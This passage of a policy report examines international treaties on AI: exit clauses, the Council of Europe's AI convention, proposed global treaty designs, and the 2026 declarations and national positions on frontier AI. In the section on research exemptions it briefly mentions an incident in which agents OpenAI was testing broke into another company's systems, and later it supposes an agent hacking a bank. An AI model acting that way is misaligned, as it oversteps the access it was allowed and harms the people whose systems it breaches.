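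The clause delayed the second US exit much less, because the three-year minimum had already passed. The United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) records that the United States gave notice on 27 January 2025, a week after Trump returned to office, and ceased to be a party on 27 January 2026.

By then the administration had also decided to leave the climate convention. In February 2025 Trump had ordered a review of treaties and organisations that might be contrary to American interests, according to Scientific American. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum directing the government to withdraw from 66 of them, including the convention and the IPCC (WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026)). The United States gave formal notice on 27 February. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7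 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the convention, but not to the Paris Agreement.

E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) calls the US exit from the UN climate convention unprecedented. It is also harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join Paris. Biden could bring the US back into Paris within a month of taking office because it had never left the convention. After February 2027, a president would have to rejoin the convention before returning to Paris.

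Lawyers disagree about how to do that. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, calls the withdrawal unlawful and fears that a new two-thirds vote in the Senate would be nearly impossible to win. It also says the next president could reverse the withdrawal and re-enter without Congress first undoing Trump's decision. One argument for this view is that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, but no American court has settled the question.

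The episode weakens one of the main arguments for a framework convention, that it keeps a reluctant country in the talks after it rejects stricter rules. The climate convention kept the United States involved for more than thirty years, through its rejection of Kyoto and its first exit from Paris. Yet Scientific American notes that the United States sent no delegation to COP30 in 2025, when it was still a party to both the convention and the Paris Agreement. Senate approval also protected membership less than it had seemed to, so the United States might need two-thirds of the Senate to join an AI treaty but only a president's decision to leave it. Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, predicts that uncertainty about the American commitment on climate will last for the foreseeable future, and other governments would have the same doubt about an American promise on AI.

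### Objectives and exit in an agreement to limit frontier AI

A state may want to leave a treaty because the treaty has achieved its purpose or because membership no longer suits the state. A July 2026 paper by Finke argues that negotiators should make the first kind of exit more likely and the second less likely. It assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap training compute and that some less capable states have not joined. The question is when the parties should raise or abolish the cap.

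Existing treaties give little guidance. Finke examined the exit terms of eight treaties and treaty systems, covering nuclear, biological and naval arms as well as climate and ozone. None specified what would count as success and end the agreement. The exit terms mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave. The table compares some of them with those of the climate treaties.

| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | States that have left |
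|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | 1 year, after 3 years | No | United States, from February 2027 |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after 3 years | No | United States, twice |
| Ozone convention | 1 year, after 4 years | No | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
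| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No | Japan, by notice in 1934 |

Requiring states to give a reason for leaving has not prevented disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and many other parties still do not accept that it validly left. Negotiators could instead omit an exit clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state could then leave only if all the parties consented, the parties had intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. But some governments would refuse to join a treaty they could not leave, and little would stop a great power from leaving anyway.

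The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, unusually ended for all parties if one gave notice. This resembles Barrett's three-member treaty, in which each state stays because the others would give up if it left. A similar rule could work between the United States and China if both feared an unrestricted race, but it would also let either end the limits for everyone.

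Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing the cap. Those conditions would have to address loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

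Unlike the ozone negotiators, Finke would set binding limits first and leave the rules for ending them until later, because AI advances much faster than ozone loss did. This would protect against harm during the negotiations, but the parties would have to agree at the start on the kind of limit that framework conventions usually postpone.

Finke acknowledges a weakness in the fixed term. Companies that expected the cap to expire could prepare for much larger training runs and start them as soon as it did. A government that wanted the limits to end could also refuse every proposed condition and wait. If unanimity looks too unlikely, Finke would let a chosen group of parties approve the next phase. The parties would then have to decide whether to include both the United States and China, each of which would probably insist on being in the group.

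The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Wide membership would therefore make a treaty harder to leave as well as harder to undercut.

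Four months' notice is short for a treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 agreements in which only about 28 per cent had a notice period of four months or less. A year, as in the climate treaties, would give the other parties more time to persuade a departing state to stay, but it would exceed the estimated seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. A government that feared losing its lead might then prefer to break the treaty in secret. Four months' notice would reduce that temptation, but the other parties would have less time to respond and would need inspectors to remain in the departing state's data centres until the day it left.

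## Existing and proposed framework conventions on AI

One AI treaty already has "framework convention" in its title. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that negotiated the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, adopted it in 2024, but by mid-2026 only the EU had ratified it. Researchers have designed more ambitious global treaties. In 2026 governments also issued several declarations and calls on controlling advanced AI, but none is yet a draft framework convention.

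### How the Council of Europe wrote its treaty

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents its 46 member governments, decided in May 2019 to examine whether AI needed a new legal framework. In December 2020, an expert committee published a study comparing two kinds of treaty. An ordinary convention would impose concrete duties and give individuals rights, while a framework convention would state broad principles and leave governments considerable freedom in applying them. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) reports that the study gave three reasons in favour of a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to be bound by looser ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

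The ozone and climate negotiators had similar reasons for starting with general duties, but they expected to write detailed rules later. In the Council of Europe's study, "framework" mainly meant that governments would have discretion. The preamble of the Council's finished AI treaty notes that "further instruments" may supplement it, but no article requires the parties to negotiate any.

A second committee negotiated the text in ten plenary sessions, starting in April 2022. The EU and eleven states from outside the Council took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan, along with 68 representatives of civil society and industry. China, India and Brazil did not take part. The drafting group met in confidence, so the public record contains little about which governments asked for which concessions. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and concluded that the level of protection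 fell during the talks. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, five years after it first took up the subject, and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September.

### What the parties must do

The Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) has 36 articles. It is meant to make everything people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its definition of an AI system, taken from the OECD, is broad enough to cover both a program that has learned to rank job applicants and a frontier model.

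Most of the duties say that each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures towards a stated end, such as transparency, privacy or equality. A few are more specific. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the people affected must be able to complain to an authority and to obtain enough information to contest a decision made with it. Governments must have measures to assess and reduce risks, which should include testing a system before its first use "where appropriate". They must also consider whether any uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each government decides that for itself.

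The explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) shows that a party may have to change little. Because a party may "maintain" measures, it can rely on laws it already has, and administrative measures can be enough. The treaty is not intended to create new human rights. A country with good laws on data protection and discrimination might therefore be able to ratify without passing a new law.

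Stoyanova argues that general wording does not necessarily make the obligations weak. The measures must be consistent with human rights law, which already binds the parties. The European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone challenging an automated decision on welfare benefits could gain from the AI convention's principle of transparency, even though the convention gives them no new right. But the court has jurisdiction only over the Council's members, so this would not help anyone in the United States, Canada or Japan.

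The convention sets no compute threshold, lists no dangerous capabilities, and does not mention loss of control. Its duty to manage risks could still apply to frontier models, since a model that helped someone kill many people would threaten the right to life. Each government would decide what that duty required of its own developers.

### Companies, national security and research

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party formally declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. According to the explanatory report, these measures may be voluntary, although the negotiators expected governments that chose this option to develop their approach over time. A party can change its declaration at any time.

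By June 2026, three signatories had declared how they would address companies under the convention. Norway will apply the convention's duties to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, a 2024 law that already regulates companies selling or using AI in the EU. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures instead. The United States has made no declaration, but would have to make one if it ratified the convention.

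The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI and digital policy, was disappointed that the text did not fully cover the private sector, where it believes the systems with the greatest impact are used. This gap is serious for frontier AI because private companies build nearly all the models. Most greenhouse gas emissions also come from private activity, but the Kyoto Protocol counted those emissions against a country's target regardless of who produced them.

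A party also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. If an intelligence agency and a hospital use the same model, the convention still applies to the hospital's use. The convention applies to ordinary police work too, unless national security is at stake. It does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from the organisation's work.

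Research and development is a third exception. The convention does not apply to systems not yet available for use, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This could exclude much of what worries governments about frontier AI, since a developer may train and study a powerful model for months before releasing it. The testing condition might cover a case like the Hugging Face incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. But the parties only have to exchange information about such risks "as appropriate", with no deadline.

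### One ratification out of five

The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention was not in force when the record was last changed, on 29 June 2026.

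The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably come from the 15 members that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and several very small states. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), Moldova, Canada and Israel said in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification. Only Moldova is a member, so even if all of these countries ratified, two more members would still have to do so.

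The AI convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the remaining ratifications all came in December 2026, that date would be 1 April 2027. The climate convention needed fifty ratifications and entered into force within two years of its adoption, whereas the AI convention needs five and had one after 25 months. A low threshold and flexible duties have not been enough to produce quick ratification, perhaps because few governments see a disadvantage in waiting.

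### A conference of the parties with limited powers

Like the climate convention, the Council's treaty has a COP, which can recommend how to interpret the treaty, help settle disputes and consider additions or amendments. Each party must report to the COP within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent national body that oversees compliance. The treaty has no penalties. The COP has to meet only when the Council's secretary general considers it necessary, or when the Committee of Ministers or most of the parties ask it to, rather than every year.

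The Conference of the Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention has much less control over its treaty than the climate COP does. It can propose an amendment, but the Committee of Ministers has to approve it. The amendment then takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so a single government could block it by doing nothing. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol took eight years to enter into force, even though it needed acceptance from only three-quarters of the parties.

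Admitting new states is also difficult. Members of the Council, the EU and the outside states that helped negotiate the text may join by ratifying. Any other state, including China, India, Brazil and Singapore, needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every existing party. Leaving is easier. A party can give notice at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect about three months later, compared with at least a year under the climate convention.

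No protocol on frontier AI is in preparation. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) put a committee of government representatives in charge of promoting the convention until the COP exists. The committee's planned work for 2026 and 2027 consists of studies and guidance, mostly on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The closest thing to a protocol is a legal instrument that would apply the convention to AI in schools, which the Council of Europe's education experts were due to propose by the end of 2026.

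The Council of Europe could add a protocol to its AI convention even though the convention has no article on protocols. Its cybercrime convention has a similar clause on additions, and the Council opened protocols to it in 2003 and 2022. But the education proposal covers a side issue, as the protocols to the biodiversity treaties did, and the Council's mandate makes it hard to go further. A protocol could strengthen people's rights against automated decisions, but one that limited military models would conflict with the Council's statute, which excludes defence.

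### Written designs for a global treaty

Several researchers have proposed treaties aimed more directly at frontier AI. The most elaborate framework convention among them is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), which Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Its overall goal is to share the benefits of AI, manage its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about humanity's future with it. The paper lists nine possible protocols and outlines the first, on safety, which would sort AI into four tiers of risk. It also proposes a council, a commission, an agency and a joint laboratory.

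Starting with safety would help the parties avoid the biodiversity regime's mistake. The tiers could also make the rules easier to update, because the parties could move a type of model between tiers without writing a new treaty. But the safety protocol would have to give them this power from the start, as the Montreal Protocol did for changes to existing limits, or each move would need an amendment.

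The CIGI plan's size is a weakness. Climate negotiators had one of their worst disputes over control of a single fund, and four new bodies could cause several more. Nine protocols could also require nine rounds of ratification, each producing a different set of members. Supporters can reply that the parties need not create everything at once. The order would then matter more than the full list, and the agency would have to come early if the safety protocol depended on it.

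Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention that would name the protocols the parties had to negotiate next, possibly with a deadline for each. It would also include basic verification from the outset and economic incentives to join. Each of these features fills a gap in the 1992 climate convention, which named no protocols and did not penalize states for staying out. If governments disagreed at first about a strict limit, the hybrid convention would still depend on a later agreement to set it.

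In 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would include its main rule in the treaty text rather than leave it to a protocol. Any developer that wanted to train a model above a compute threshold would have to accept audits overseen by the network of AI safety institutes. The treaty is "conditional" because developers could continue unless the network found the risks unacceptable.

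This condition could make the treaty easier to accept because governments would not have to agree on how dangerous AI is before signing. Those that think the danger is exaggerated can expect their developers to pass the audits, and those that fear a catastrophe get a way to stop one. But the disagreement would return with the first inconclusive audit, when the institutes had to decide what counted as unacceptable. A developer's home government might also reject a decision to pause the developer's most advanced model, particularly if foreign officials had helped make that decision.

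Finke's July 2026 agreement, with its five-year limit on training compute, is the strictest of these designs and the least like a framework convention.

| Design | Scope | First binding duty | Trigger for protocols | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Measures to protect rights and manage risks | None | National oversight bodies and reports to the COP |
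| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Benefits, global risks and shared decisions | General duties, then a safety protocol with four risk tiers | Safety first, from a list of nine possible protocols | New international bodies, including an agency |
| Villalobos and Maas | AI in general | Detailed duties wherever states already agree | A list in the convention, possibly with deadlines | Basic verification and economic incentives |
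| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a compute threshold | Audits of models, security and management | None needed for the main rule | Safety institutes that can pause development |
| Finke | The largest training runs | A cap on training compute | None, but the parties must agree on conditions for relaxing the cap | Mainly reputation |

The choice between these designs depends partly on how soon a government thinks a dangerous model might appear. Villalobos and Maas offer a plausible way to build lasting institutions with wide membership. The conditional treaty would offer more protection in its first years, since the audits would begin as soon as it took effect. A hybrid convention could combine the two by including the audit requirement among its first duties, but the United States and China would then have to agree to outside audits at the start.

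### July to September 2026

Governments have so far discussed institutions and principles rather than any of these texts. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". China's foreign ministry had earlier presented the plan as a response to developing countries' wishes and a way to close the gap in access to AI.

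The organisation's announced aims do not include limits on any kind of model or a programme of protocols. It could still become important, since framework conventions also begin with a standing body and a broad goal. But its origins give some support to Villalobos and Maas's fear that AI law will split into two blocs.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same month. UN Secretary-General Guterres said that 111 participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI, allAfrica reports. This supports the case for a UN forum, because most of these countries had no part in the smaller meetings where governments had discussed AI safety.

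In late September, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. According to Garekar, it calls for binding international government oversight of frontier models instead of self-regulation by companies. This is the firmest demand that any group of governments made during the year. The declaration is not binding, and its call for binding oversight could lead to a framework convention, a single detailed treaty or stronger powers for an existing body.

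Singapore signed that declaration too. On 26 September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, cautiously suggested a UN framework convention, asking governments to "explore all options, including the idea of" such a treaty. He did not present a text or a timetable. He also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, and named as models the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates global telecommunications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework in his own speech.

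Balakrishnan was more specific about the rules. He wanted rigorous testing before companies deploy a model, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thought it too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the money at stake for companies. Such a convention would therefore regulate how developers proceed, unlike Finke's proposed cap. Balakrishnan also said that every state, including those without advanced models, must have a meaningful stake in the result.

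### Paris, Bridgetown and Manchester

On 9 November, nine heads of state or government and the heads of nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. According to France's president, Emmanuel Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November.

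The Paris signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that people can compare them. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having a way to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment goes further than the Council of Europe's convention, which mostly exempts systems that are not yet available for use.

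Other promises are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they will follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The declaration therefore depends on national law for its force, and it does not call for a treaty.

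Its signatories also overlap heavily with the supporters of the Council of Europe's convention. All nine governments on the first list except Bahrain and Sierra Leone had signed that convention or belonged to the EU. The two texts show that a group of mostly rich democracies can agree on principles for AI, but they don't show that the agreement is spreading to the countries whose participation would matter most.

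Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the end of the summit, Guterres asked UN members to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries that need help putting these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop the framework within a year and to put credible oversight in place.

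Guterres requested a "risk management framework" but did not specify a treaty, so governments could satisfy his request with a set of voluntary standards instead of a framework convention. A year would be very little time to negotiate a binding text. The climate negotiators took almost 17 months from their mandate to the adoption of the convention, and the Council of Europe's committee took about two years from its first session. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to keep to the deadline.

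The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in developing countries' ability to build and use AI. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country access to a basic level of computing power, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. As with the climate convention, developing countries are likely to want firm promises of support before they accept new duties.

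Britain plans to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact, which the UK Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and using AI for good purposes. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over the Paris meeting. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so a compact would be a political agreement unless governments later turned it into a treaty.

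### The American and Chinese positions

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention under President Biden on the day it opened in September 2024, but has not ratified it. President Trump has since rejected strict international rules, telling foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The United States was not on the Paris declaration's published list of signatories.

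The administration has instead made voluntary agreements with American companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This kind of audit system would be useful to a future treaty, since the conditional treaty also depends on audits. But the auditors would answer to American companies and officials, and other governments would have no right to see their findings.

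China has been more willing to support new international institutions, as long as it has a large part in designing them. The aims of the Shanghai organisation mention safety but put more stress on cooperation and fair access. Those aims are compatible with a UN framework convention, at least in its first and most general stage, but they leave open whether China would let foreign inspectors examine its data centres or accept a limit on its developers. Balakrishnan believes that China, having missed the industrial revolution and suffered a century of humiliation as a result, has "absolutely no intention" of missing the next one.

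These positions allow for a weak convention that China would join and the United States might not actively oppose, but a protocol with binding limits is much less likely. Direct talks between the two governments are the most likely way to change this, since each cares more about what the other does than about what the rest of the world wants. In September, Garekar described their efforts to set up a dialogue on AI safety as nascent.

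### Existing bodies and national law instead

Some governments and experts doubt that AI needs a new convention. One alternative is to extend the work of existing bodies. The Paris declaration does this by relying on an international network of institutes that measure and evaluate advanced AI, and by building on existing arrangements for reporting cyberattacks. These bodies have staff and working relationships, and governments could use them without ratifying anything. Using several bodies would also avoid the risks that Cihon and colleagues see in a single central institution.

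Existing bodies are well suited to developing tests and sharing results, but they mostly depend on companies and governments, which can stop cooperating when a result is embarrassing or commercially valuable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Balakrishnan cited as a model, can inspect nuclear sites because states have accepted binding agreements that allow it to. An AI body would need a similar legal basis to inspect a data centre whose owner objected.

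The other alternative is national law. A parliament can pass a law without waiting for other countries, and national courts can punish a company that breaks it. The EU, for example, had its own rules before it ratified the Council of Europe's convention. Stoyanova quotes a decision by EU governments that the EU will carry out the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and its other laws. The convention's main practical effect will therefore be on parties that had no such law.

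Countries can also regulate foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in their markets. Macron argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before they could sell in a country. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her government to have a "kill switch" that would cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said this "has to be a condition of the sale". She also thought a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

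The EU can impose such conditions because companies do not want to lose its market. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little bargaining power unless many small countries make the same demand together, which would itself require an international agreement. Market rules also do not cover a model that a company or an army uses only internally. National law is probably the quicker way to control products, but a government worried about a dangerous model in another country's laboratory cannot stop it with its own laws.
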